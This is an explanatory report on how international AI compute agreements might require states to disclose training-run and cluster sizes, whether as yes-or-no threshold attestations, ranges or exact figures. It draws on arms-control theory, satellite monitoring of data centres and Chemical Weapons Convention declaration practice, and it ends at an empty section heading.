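# Threshold Attestations and Quantity Reporting in Compute Agreements

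## Three ways to report computing power

A compute agreement between states limits how much computing power, or compute, each may put into artificial intelligence (AI). Developers train an AI model by using specialised chips to process a large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well. Training with more compute has generally produced more capable models. The chips are expensive, few firms can make them, and large collections of them are hard to hide, so compute is one of the few ingredients of AI that one government could hope to measure in another's territory.

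A compute agreement needs a reporting clause that sets what each party must disclose about its own activity. A party can report only whether its computing power exceeded an agreed threshold, a range that contains the amount, or the amount itself. The choice is delicate because a rival can use the same figure to check compliance and to judge the party's strength.

### What an agreement would limit

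Proposals for compute agreements restrict training runs and clusters of chips. Negotiators would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. The proposals limit computation instead because the amount is roughly known in advance and leaves physical traces.

A training run is one process of adjusting a model's parameters. Its size is usually measured as the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that the chips carry out. A cluster is a set of chips that are in one place or share fast network links, so that they can work on one task. Its size is measured as a speed, in operations per second (FLOP/s). The common unit is the H100-equivalent, which is the capacity of one NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip that performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (FP16). A chip with twice that speed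 counts as two H100-equivalents. FLOP relate to FLOP/s as distance relates to speed, so a small cluster can complete a large run if it has enough time.

There are two common ways to estimate the size of a run. One starts from the hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is always below 100%, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The other way starts from the model:

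FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text or other data the model trains on. The 6 is a rule of thumb. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training process calculates the correction.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of the first method. Sixteen H100s run at 50% utilisation, calculating with 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles each chip's speed to 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second. Together they perform 16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5, or about 1.6 × 10^16, operations per second, and reach 10^22 FLOP after 7.3 days (about 631,000 seconds). By the second method, a model with one billion parameters reaches the same total after about 1.7 trillion tokens. The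 first method uses facts about the facility and the second uses facts about the model, so an auditor who has both can check one result against the other.

### The terms of a reporting clause

The limit is the amount a party may not exceed. The reporting line is the amount above which a party must report something, and it usually lies well below the limit. An agreement can also set a reporting line with no limit, for instance by requiring parties to register large clusters without capping their size.

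A flag, or threshold attestation, is a statement of whether a run or cluster exceeded an agreed amount, such as "no training run exceeded 10^26 FLOP". A range report places the quantity in one of several intervals that the parties fixed beforehand, such as "between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP". A wide interval is also called a coarse bin. A quantity report gives the measured or estimated amount, such as "9.4 × 10^25 FLOP".

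Each of the three methods can apply to more than one kind of subject. A party might report quantities for its clusters and flags for its training runs, and most of the difficulty in drafting comes from combining methods in this way.

Parties are reluctant to disclose their posture, meaning how much computing power they have, how they use it and how close they are to a limit. A country can comply fully and still have good reason to keep its posture private.

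How much a party reveals about its posture depends on who reads the report. The first reader is the inspectorate, which receives and checks reports and may be an international organisation or an arm of the other party. The other parties come next, followed by the public, which includes companies and states outside the agreement. Arms control agreements have long treated these audiences differently. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons. It had a classified side agreement on exchanging the coordinates and site diagrams of declared arms, so each government learned the other's locations without publishing them.

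The most sensitive question about a report is who may read it, and a clause that requires "a report" without naming its readers leaves that unsettled. Giving an exact figure under seal to an international inspectorate may harm a party less than publishing a coarse range in a public register.

### No compute treaty is in force

As of December 2026, no treaty limits AI compute. Some domestic laws impose duties on developers based on the amount of computation used to develop a model, but these laws do not create obligations between states.

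The United States and China, whose participation would matter most, have so far agreed to talk. In September 2026 the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the term both leaders chose in place of artificial intelligence, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House fact sheet does not define "incident". Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said at the time that dialogue must not drift toward "global governance". In November, after the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). As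 reported, neither step addresses how much compute anyone may use.

Work on verification is also at an early stage. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examine how the United States and China might turn shared goals into claims that each can check. They say some of the available mechanisms are more mature than others, and call for more research and testing before anyone settles on a practical arrangement.

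There are, however, many drafts and proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements and their verification. Seven include a registry of where chips are, and five include some reporting of how parties use their compute. The comparison shows only whether each proposal includes these measures, so a drafter still has to decide whether each should require a number, a range or a yes-or-no answer.

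### What one draft treaty requires

The proposal by Scher and colleagues is useful here because it includes a full draft treaty. The four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. They wrote the treaty to prevent anyone from building such AI, so its numerical limits are strict. Drafters who do not share that aim can still learn from how it assigns reporting duties.

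The draft sets up a coalition under an Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body does the work of an inspectorate. For training, the text draws these lines:

- Up to 10^22 FLOP, a run needs no report and no approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a run needs a report before it starts, approval, and monitoring.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft bans the run, apart from exceptions that the Technical Body may authorise for purposes such as medicine or safety testing.
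- For post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, the ban already applies above 10^23 FLOP.

The lower limit on post-training is aimed at models that predate the agreement. The authors estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had released many of them openly, and no treaty could recall those copies. A limit on post-training can at least prevent large modifications to them.

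Leading developers were already exceeding these thresholds when the draft appeared. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the limit. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft adds that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4.

Before each monitored run, the party must send the Technical Body an estimate of the total FLOP, all the training code, and all the training data. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. The FLOP estimate reveals little compared with the code and data. Because it is a forecast, only monitoring during the run can show how much computation the developer actually uses.

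For hardware, the draft requires a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory might own. The register must list the location of the chips, their type and number, serial numbers where available, and the links between them. Parties file it within 120 days after the agreement takes effect and update it at least every 90 days. They must also announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead.

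Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, if the links between their host machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if someone has networked them to run workloads jointly. Three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building therefore form a cluster of 24 chips and go on the register. A set of slower chips also qualifies if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount on 16 H100s.

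Sixteen H100s reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but at the same rate they would need two years to reach 10^24. A cluster too small for the register can therefore easily exceed the monitoring threshold, but is poorly suited to a forbidden run. These thresholds are less effective if someone combines many small clusters, which is one reason the draft also forbids parties from splitting up clusters to avoid registration.

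The draft requires parties to report quantities above a reporting line and nothing below it. It has no range reports and does not require any party to sign a flag. A party that reports no run still in effect tells the Technical Body that nothing in its jurisdiction went above 10^22 FLOP. An unreported run above that line would be a breach whether or not anyone had signed a denial. A flag would add a named official and a dated statement, which would give inspectors something definite to test.

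The draft gives the rival state nearly the same access to reports as the inspectorate. The Technical Body must share information about declared training runs with the United States and China so that each can verify it independently, and the inspectors at the facility represent those same two governments. The Executive Council may pass sensitive information to other parties of its choice. The public gets little information. For example, when the Technical Body tests new models to revise the thresholds, MIRI describes the details of the results as secret by default. An exact FLOP estimate reported under this draft is therefore disclosed to the other great power from the first day, and a state that objects to that would have to change who may read the report, the form of the report, or both.

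The choice of form also matters because the thresholds can change. The paper describes its numbers as best guesses and predicts that better algorithms will make a run of any given size more dangerous over time. The Director-General, who heads the Technical Body, may change the FLOP thresholds or the cluster size immediately if delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Old quantity reports remain useful after such a change because anyone who has them can compare them with the new threshold. An old flag records only whether a run exceeded the former threshold, so if the threshold drops, a past "no" cannot show whether the same activity would still be lawful.

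The other feature is that MIRI expects states to adopt the text in stages. In the sequence it sketches, the United States and China first exchange information from time to time about the hardware behind their most consequential AI systems and notify each other of major training runs. They negotiate limits only afterwards. Until then, there is no limit for a flag to refer to, so the parties would have to invent a threshold or exchange ranges or quantities instead.

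### An invented example

This example is invented, and its numbers are rounder and much looser than those in the MIRI draft. Two states have signed an agreement that limits every training run to 10^26 FLOP. The agreement doesn't cap cluster size, but each state must register any cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents. Reports are due every quarter.

A threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents has some physical basis. A facility of that size draws about 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite surveillance reliable above roughly that level and doubtful below it.

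| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Share of the limit | 94% | 20% |
| Clusters that go on the register (H100-equivalents) | 60,000 and 20,000 | 12,000 |
| Clusters below the reporting line (H100-equivalents) | 9,800, 9,500 and 4,000 | none |
| Training flag | No run exceeded 10^26 FLOP | No run exceeded 10^26 FLOP |

State A owns 103,300 H100-equivalents, but its register lists only 80,000. The other 23,300 are in three clusters below the reporting threshold, so State A broke no rule by leaving them out. They amount to nearly twice State B's total capacity.

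Both states truthfully file the same flag on training, but State A is much closer to the limit of 10^26 FLOP. By the hardware formula, its cluster of 60,000 H100-equivalents performs about 2.4 × 10^19 operations per second at 40% utilisation and completes a run of 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 46 days. Three more days at that pace would take the run past the limit. State B's cluster takes 49 days to complete its run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP and would need more than six further months to reach the limit.

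## What each form of report reveals to a rival

States A and B filed identical flags, so a rival who reads only the flags cannot tell the two states apart. A range or a quantity might have revealed much more. A drafter can measure how much more before choosing a form, but must first assume what the rival already believed.

### Measuring disclosure in bits

A rival might think a state's largest run used between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, with every position in that range equally likely on a logarithmic scale. It would then assign a probability of one third to each tenfold step: 10^24 to 10^25, 10^25 to 10^26, and 10^26 to 10^27.

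A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. One bit halves the possibilities and two bits quarter them. If one answer was less likely than the other, it carries more information when it comes. An answer with probability p carries log2(1/p) bits, and the average for a report is:

average information = sum, over all possible answers, of p × log2(1/p)

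For a flag at 10^26 FLOP, the rival expects "no" with a probability of two thirds and "yes" with a probability of one third. A "no" carries 0.58 bits of information and a "yes" carries 1.58, for an average of about 0.9. A range report always carries log2(3), or about 1.6 bits, because the three tenfold ranges are equally likely. A figure with two significant digits can take 270 values across those ranges and carries about 7.8 bits on average. It would carry 8.1 bits if all the values were equally likely, but on a logarithmic scale the values at the bottom of each range are more likely than those at the top, because the gap from 1.0 to 1.1 is 10% and the gap from 9.8 to 9.9 is only 1%.

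| Form of report | Average information | Rival's belief about State A's largest run | Rival's belief about State B's largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag at 10^26 FLOP | 0.9 bits | Between 10^24 and 10^26 | Between 10^24 and 10^26 |
| Three tenfold ranges | 1.6 bits | Between 10^25 and 10^26 | Between 10^25 and 10^26 |
| Two significant digits | 7.8 bits | 9.4 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 |

After reading State A's flag, the rival sees only a 2% chance that the run is above 90% of the limit, although it is at 94%. The range report raises that chance to just under 5%, but it still puts the two states in the same interval, although State A's run is almost five times as large as State B's. With these boundaries, only a quantity report distinguishes a state close to the limit from one far below it. Other boundaries would separate the two states, so where to place the boundaries is a separate drafting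 question.

Bits are a useful measure, but they have two weaknesses. They count every distinction equally, while a rival may care a lot whether a run reached 90% of the limit and very little whether it was 2.0 or 2.1 × 10^25. They also depend on what the rival already believes. A rival who was already 95% sure that a state would comply gets only 0.3 bits from the flag, and one who thinks a government would sign "no" whatever it had done learns nothing from the signature until someone audits it.

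### What a flag leaves out and what it gives away

A "no" doesn't show how far a state was below the limit, how much spare capacity it has, or whether its training runs are growing. A state that trained one model just below 10^26 FLOP files the same flag as a state that trained five. If a state's largest run doubled each quarter, from 2 to 4 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP, three quantity reports would let a rival predict that the next run will break the limit. The three flags would all be "no", the same as for a state whose runs had not grown.

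Flags reveal more when the answer changes. This matters most for a flag at a reporting line below the limit, where "yes" is a lawful answer. If a state answers "no" at 10^25 FLOP for several quarters and then "yes", its rivals know in which quarter it crossed the line. A rival who also knows from other sources that the state's largest run doubles each quarter can conclude that the new run lies between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a far narrower range than the tenfold ones in the table.

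Flags at several thresholds add up to a range report. Flags at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP place the state in one of the three ranges above and give the rival the same 1.6 bits. The second flag adds about 0.7 bits, less than the first, because the two answers overlap. Nine thresholds give the rival ten ranges. Negotiators who add flags one at a time, each for a good reason, can therefore end up with a range report that nobody decided to adopt. Revising a threshold can have a similar effect. If a state answered "no" at 10^26 FLOP last quarter and answers "yes" about the same run after the threshold drops to 5 × 10^25, the rival can place that run between the two thresholds, which is a factor of two.

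### The trade-off between transparency and security

Even a state that complies with an agreement may object to revealing a little more information. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why. Arming is expensive, so two rivals could both gain by settling on the outcome that an arms race would produce and saving the money, yet they seldom do. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, but a state can remove that fear by letting its rival inspect. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because inspection would reveal too much.

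Their model has one state that may arm and another that monitors it. It rests on three premises:

- A deal saves both sides the cost of arming or fighting, and the monitoring state can use part of the saving to reward compliance.
- The arming state can cheat in secret, and the monitor is more likely to notice if the state opens itself to inspection.
- Openness may also expose facts unrelated to compliance, such as the weak points of a military base. These can help the monitor in a conflict and never harm it.

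The arming state will not cheat in secret if its expected loss from doing so is at least as large as its expected gain. In slightly simplified notation:

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the saving from the deal, G is the advantage of being newly armed over being caught and punished, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ is the weight that states give to the next period. Better monitoring raises τ, which raises the left-hand side. Deterring cheating therefore takes a minimum level of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, beyond which the monitor has learned so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own arms than to keep the deal. A deal with inspections is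 possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If openness exposed nothing of military use, there would be no maximum and the two sides could always find a deal. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results hold when both states can arm.

In the model, the faster a state can break an agreement, the more closely others must watch it. State A is only three days of computation from the limit, so it needs closer monitoring than State B, but the flag does not report that distance.

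### The historical evidence and its critics

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three periods that together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending in the past two centuries.

Iraq obstructed inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, even though it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. The office that had hidden those programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. An inspector who could confirm that the weapons were gone would also have learned how Saddam was protected. Captured recordings of his meetings show officials discussing this danger.

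Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but failed to limit air and land forces, which would have needed inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly to hide its weakness. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level" and that this was acceptable only while other countries did not know. State B is in a similar position, because a quantity report would show its rivals how little it is doing.

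The most relevant precedent for reporting forms is the Cold War negotiation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then found that it could not accept them on its own territory. In the second round it proposed permanent access to a single production facility, with a sensor that in effect produced a flag, showing whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the others. The treaty followed in 1987. The sensor's contribution is hard to judge, because in the same years the Soviet leadership decided that its military had exaggerated the danger of inspections.

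Other researchers put politics first. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before the design of verification matters, and that they do not seem to be. Coe and Vaynman replied to earlier versions of this argument that domestic opponents are strong precisely because no acceptable inspection would satisfy them. Vaynman has since given politics a larger role. According to the summary in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, she finds in her 2026 book that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make agreements possible. The two accounts are compatible, but a drafter should not expect a well-chosen reporting form to create the will for a treaty.

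*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) raises a second objection, specific to AI. It accepts the trade-off in general but argues that it is mild for an agreement on superintelligence. A superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that foreign governments can observe anyway, and the danger of a race is so great that states would accept some exposure. The paper draws on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which relates the trade-off to how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is embedded in a country's economy and armed forces. AI in general does badly on both counts, but the largest training projects may do better, especially if states keep them away from the computers that run military AI. *The Manhattan Trap* concedes that its argument weakens if developers can spread a large run over many ordinary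 sites.

### Whether flags escape the trade-off

A flag limits what the report discloses, but not what an inspector sees while checking it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of inspectors who enter a data centre to certify how much compute it holds and, while there, learn what security systems it uses. They would learn this whether they were certifying a number or a "no".

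A flag avoids the trade-off between transparency and security only if the rival never handles the evidence behind it. A device like the INF sensor, or a cryptographic equivalent, can ensure this by outputting only the answer. Coe and Vaynman suggest another way, a third-party monitor with full access that tells the rival only whether the state complied. In principle this removes the trade-off, but each side must trust the monitor to report violations and keep secrets. The United States reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspections in Iraq, so there is precedent for distrust. Under the MIRI draft, the inspectors represent the two rival governments, so replacing the FLOP estimate with a flag would protect very little.

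### When states may volunteer a number

Some agreements might require only a flag and let parties add a number if they wish, but this option can undo the secrecy the flag provides. Coe and Vaynman's model already assumes that a state will have released any information that helps it. Two economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, separately worked out the consequences of such voluntary disclosure in 1981, using sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it to buyers. Sellers of the best goods disclose, buyers think less of those who stay silent, and sellers of the next-best goods then have a reason to disclose too. This process, known as unravelling, continues until only sellers of the worst goods are silent.

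The same can happen below a compute limit. Suppose that every state has truthfully answered "no" at 10^26 FLOP, that each wants to look as far below the limit as possible, and that rivals assume a silent state is at the middle of the remaining range on a logarithmic scale. The range starts at 10^24 to 10^26, with its middle at 10^25, so every state below 10^25 publishes its number. Rivals then place silent states between 10^25 and 10^26, with the middle at 3.2 × 10^25. State B, at 2 × 10^25, would now be overestimated if it stayed silent, so it publishes. The middle keeps rising, to 5.6 × 10^25 and then 7.5 × 10^25. In the seventh step it reaches 9.6 × 10^25, and State A publishes too. Governments can foresee these steps and publish at once.

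The result depends on strong assumptions. Everyone must agree that a lower number is better news. Rivals must be able to verify the number, or the state could invent a low one. They must know that the state has the number and draw the sceptical conclusion if the state withholds it. Finally, the act of disclosure must not itself burden or harm the state.

Compute agreements are likely to violate at least two of these assumptions. Reporting a low number reassures a rival about compliance but may also expose weakness, as the British Admiralty feared. Reporting a high one may invite a response. Coe and Vaynman cite work by David Lindsey and by Branislav Slantchev in which states conceal their strength, even at the risk of war, so that opponents cannot prepare countermeasures. Because a state may have reason to withhold either a low or a high number, a rival cannot tell from silence alone which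 one it is hiding.

Unravelling can stop partway if publishing has drawbacks. Suppose a state publishes only if its number is less than half of what rivals would assume if it stayed silent. Unravelling then ends at a quarter of the limit. States below 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP publish, including State B, while State A stays silent and its rivals infer that it is between that figure and the limit. If the number must be less than a third of what rivals would assume, unravelling ends at one ninth of the limit, about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and both states stay silent.

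A drafter who wants parties to keep reporting flags should therefore require flags from everyone, rather than let each party choose between a flag and a quantity. Parties can also agree not to publish or certify individual figures. An official could still hint at a figure in a speech, but an unaudited figure puts much less pressure on the other parties.

### What outsiders can already see

A reporting form can protect only what rivals cannot find out themselves, and they can find out a lot about large sites. Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains a public database of AI data centres. According to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the database covered 13 large US sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts coverage at 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because the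 total is uncertain. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and other sources, so these figures are probably a lower bound on what a rival government knows.

The researchers find sites through news reports, permits and satellite images, and recognise them by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. They use the type of cooling unit and the number and size of its fans to estimate how much power the computers can draw. About 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is much narrower than a tenfold range. Converting power into a chip count adds some error, because the researchers often have to infer the chip type from the owner and the opening date.

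Outside observers can also track a site's growth. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the expansion of a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia building by building, from signs such as the coloured streaks that turning cooling fans leave in images. It estimates 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August 2026. If China reported only that the site exceeded 10,000 H100-equivalents, the report would conceal almost nothing about the site's size or growth.

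Public data covers some countries better than others, however. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which uses Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites then in the database were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. The same flag may therefore leave more hidden in China than in the United States, where permits and company statements are easier to find. American negotiators could reasonably ask for something in return.

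Size matters even more than location. Many sites below 100 megawatts are missing from Epoch AI's database, and small ones are hard to recognise from above, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs large cooling plants that look out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. They report that one image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Deliberate concealment can make larger facilities hard to recognise too. They do not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

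In the invented example, a rival could probably find State A's clusters of 60,000 and 20,000 H100-equivalents and State B's cluster of 12,000, but might well miss State A's three smaller clusters. Reporting those three with only a flag or a coarse range would withhold information the rival may not already have. An exact register entry for State A's largest cluster would reveal little new beyond its serial numbers and network details.

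Knowing the size of a cluster also changes how much a rival learns from a training flag. At 40% utilisation, State B's cluster performs at most 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP in a 90-day quarter. A rival who has estimated the cluster's size and believes State B has no other can already infer that no run started and finished in that quarter exceeded 10^26 FLOP, so the flag gives it zero bits of information. State A's flag is the same, but its largest cluster could perform 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in the same time, so the rival learns about half a bit from the flag if the starting belief is otherwise the same.

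Observers know much less about how anyone uses the chips. Epoch AI says that even after a perfect analysis of a site, it sometimes cannot tell who uses it or what share each user has. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) concludes that governments can broadly track each other's investments in chips and power but do not reliably know what the chips compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats satellite images as a less robust supplement to other checks.

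At Horinger, 81,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a quarter if Huawei had networked all the buildings for a single run. The same chips could instead answer users' requests all quarter and train nothing. Satellite images cannot show which happened, so a flag on the largest training run would give a rival new information while keeping the actual workload private.

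## Drawing the ranges

Tenfold ranges do not separate States A and B, but they are only one way to divide the scale. A drafter must choose the number of ranges, their widths, their boundaries, and whether the highest range has an upper limit. Depending on these choices, a range report can reveal little more than a flag or nearly as much as a quantity.

### Equal ratios and a boundary at the limit

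The top of each compute range should be the same multiple of its bottom, because training runs differ in size by factors of thousands or millions.

Ranges of equal width work poorly for such quantities. In the invented example, ten ranges of 10^25 FLOP each would cover everything up to the limit. The lowest would include both a run of 10^22 FLOP and one 900 times as large, while a state near the limit would have to disclose the size of its run to within about 10%. If run sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, half of all reports would fall in the lowest range and only 2% in the highest.

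With equal ratios, the choice of ratio fixes the number of ranges:

number of ranges = log(top ÷ bottom) ÷ log(ratio)

Two tenfold ranges or four half-decade ranges cover the span from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. A half-decade is half of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 3.2, so every second boundary is a power of ten. Ranges with a factor of two would take almost seven steps, and boundaries counted down from 10^26 would miss both 10^25 and 10^24. That is inconvenient because proposals tend to use powers of ten, as the MIRI draft does.

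One boundary should coincide with the limit. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP but a range spans 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26. A lawful run of 9 × 10^25 and an unlawful one of 2 × 10^26 would produce the same report, and the inspectorate would have to ask for the number to tell them apart. With a boundary at the limit, every range report also shows whether the run exceeded it, as the flag does. If the parties expect to lower the limit later, they can agree to move it only to an existing boundary, so that old reports still show which past runs exceeded the new limit.

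The highest lawful range for training runs should end at the limit. If the agreement does not cap cluster size, the highest range for clusters has no such endpoint. An open range such as "above 100,000 H100-equivalents" would treat a site of 110,000 and a site of two million alike, giving the most secrecy to the states with the largest sites. More sites would also fall into that range as they grew. If a state's largest site tripled every year, it would cross a threefold range in about a year and a tenfold range in about two, so the parties would need to add ranges at the top regularly.

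### The chemical weapons ranges

The main working precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons but lets the civilian chemical industry keep using many of the same substances. Member states send yearly declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose Technical Secretariat carries out inspections. The system is still running, and OPCW (2026) lists 66 states with declarable activities for 2025.

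The Convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules. Schedule 1 has the most dangerous ones, with few peaceful uses, and Schedule 3 has those that industry makes in bulk. States declare amounts for Schedules 1 and 2. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) asks for three significant figures, so a state declares 7.80 tonnes for a plant that consumed 12 tonnes of a 65% solution of a Schedule 2 chemical. The state declares only a range for a plant that makes a Schedule 3 chemical.

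Ranges also apply to "discrete organic chemicals", which include most carbon compounds outside the schedules. Among these, PSF chemicals, which contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, get closer scrutiny under the Convention because many chemical weapons also contain these elements. *Verification Annex Part VIII* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) gives the ranges for Schedule 3, and *Verification Annex Part IX* on the same site gives the others.

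| Product | Declaration required above | Ranges, in tonnes per year | Routine inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 3 chemical | 30 tonnes | 30 to 200; 200 to 1,000; 1,000 to 10,000; 10,000 to 100,000; above 100,000 | 200 tonnes |
| Discrete organic chemicals, total for the site | 200 tonnes | Under 1,000; 1,000 to 10,000; above 10,000 | 200 tonnes |
| PSF chemical | 30 tonnes | Under 200; 200 to 1,000; 1,000 to 10,000; above 10,000 | 200 tonnes |

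The upper ranges each span a factor of ten. The lower ones span factors of five to seven, because 200 tonnes is also the level above which the Secretariat may carry out routine inspections. For Schedule 3 and PSF chemicals, the declared range therefore shows whether production is above that level. A compute agreement could likewise put a range boundary wherever a party's duties change, as well as at the limit.

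A set of ranges needs a rule for values that fall on a boundary. The OPCW handbook puts a plant that makes exactly 1,000 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the lower range, but a site that makes the same amount of discrete organic chemicals in the higher one.

The form of report also affects how often a state must update it. States declare expected production for the coming year under both Schedule 2 and Schedule 3. If plans change, they must report any increase in the expected figure for a Schedule 2 chemical, but for a Schedule 3 chemical they must report only a move to a higher range. A Schedule 3 plant could raise its planned production from 1,100 to 9,900 tonnes without triggering this duty. Wide ranges for compute forecasts would likewise spare developers frequent amendments but give the inspectorate less warning.

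### Who sees the ranges

The ranges apply to individual plants, but each state must also declare how much of each Schedule 3 chemical the whole country produced, imported and exported, again to three figures. Where only one plant makes a chemical, readers can work out roughly how much it produced from the national total, despite the range. This may happen often, since most states have few Schedule 3 sites, according to OPCW's *Updated Assessment of a Methodology* (2013). Figures for trade with a particular state can be less precise. For example, a country that exported 25 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to another state can enter "<30 tonnes" for that state.

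The Secretariat receives all of this, but other governments are entitled to less. Under Part VIII, they may request a list of Schedule 3 sites with each site's owner, address, main activities and chemicals. The production range is not among the listed items. Part IX lets them request the lists of other chemical plants, "including" their names, locations and activities, but does not specify whether they also receive the ranges. According to the handbook, even highly protected information goes to other governments where the Convention's Confidentiality Annex requires it, so leaving the ranges off one list does not guarantee that they stay secret.

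Inspectors may see more than the declaration contains. In *Inspection Preparation Advice for Schedule 3 Declarers*, ISP, the Swedish authority for the Convention, advises sites to have the figures behind each declaration ready, possibly by month, week or batch. But under Part VIII, inspectors get access to records only if they and the inspected state agree that it would help. A compute agreement that uses ranges to protect developers should therefore specify separately which records inspectors may read and copy.

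### How ranges guide inspections

The Secretariat cannot visit every plant. Gulay and Forman of the OPCW report, in *Data Analytics and the CWC* (2015), that it had 4,278 sites making discrete organic chemicals to choose from for 2015 and a budget for 169 inspections, or about 4% of them. The Convention requires a random choice, weighted by geography and by what the Secretariat knows about each site. OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) gives the formula for the second part:

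score = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

N is the number of relevant plants on the site. M depends on the production range, G on the type of product, P on whether the site has a PSF plant, and A on how recently inspectors visited. M is 3 for a site that makes 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year and 1 for a site above or below that range. The OPCW does not explain why it gives the middle range more weight. A plausible reason is that the largest plants tend to make one bulk product continuously, while medium-sized ones can switch between products more easily.

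The declared range can change a site's score considerably. A site with four plants that make pharmaceuticals (G = 7), no PSF plant and no earlier inspection (so P and A are both 1) scores 8 × 3 × 7 = 168 at 5,000 tonnes a year. At 12,000 tonnes it scores 56. The OPCW treats scores of 100 or more as high relevance, so the higher output takes the site out of that group.

The Secretariat then sorts each country's uninspected sites into thirds by score and draws 85% of first inspections from the highest third. According to OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023), sites of high relevance made up 22% of those open to inspection in 2022 but 40% of the planned inspections. Within each third, the score made little difference to which sites the Secretariat selected. The production range is only one of five factors, so its effect is probably modest. For Schedule 3 sites,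 the OPCW's 2013 assessment covers how inspections spread across countries but does not show how the ranges affect selection.

This is still useful evidence for a compute agreement. An inspectorate can use three ranges to direct its visits without learning any site's exact output in advance, and the range it watches most closely does not have to be the highest.

### Rounding plutonium

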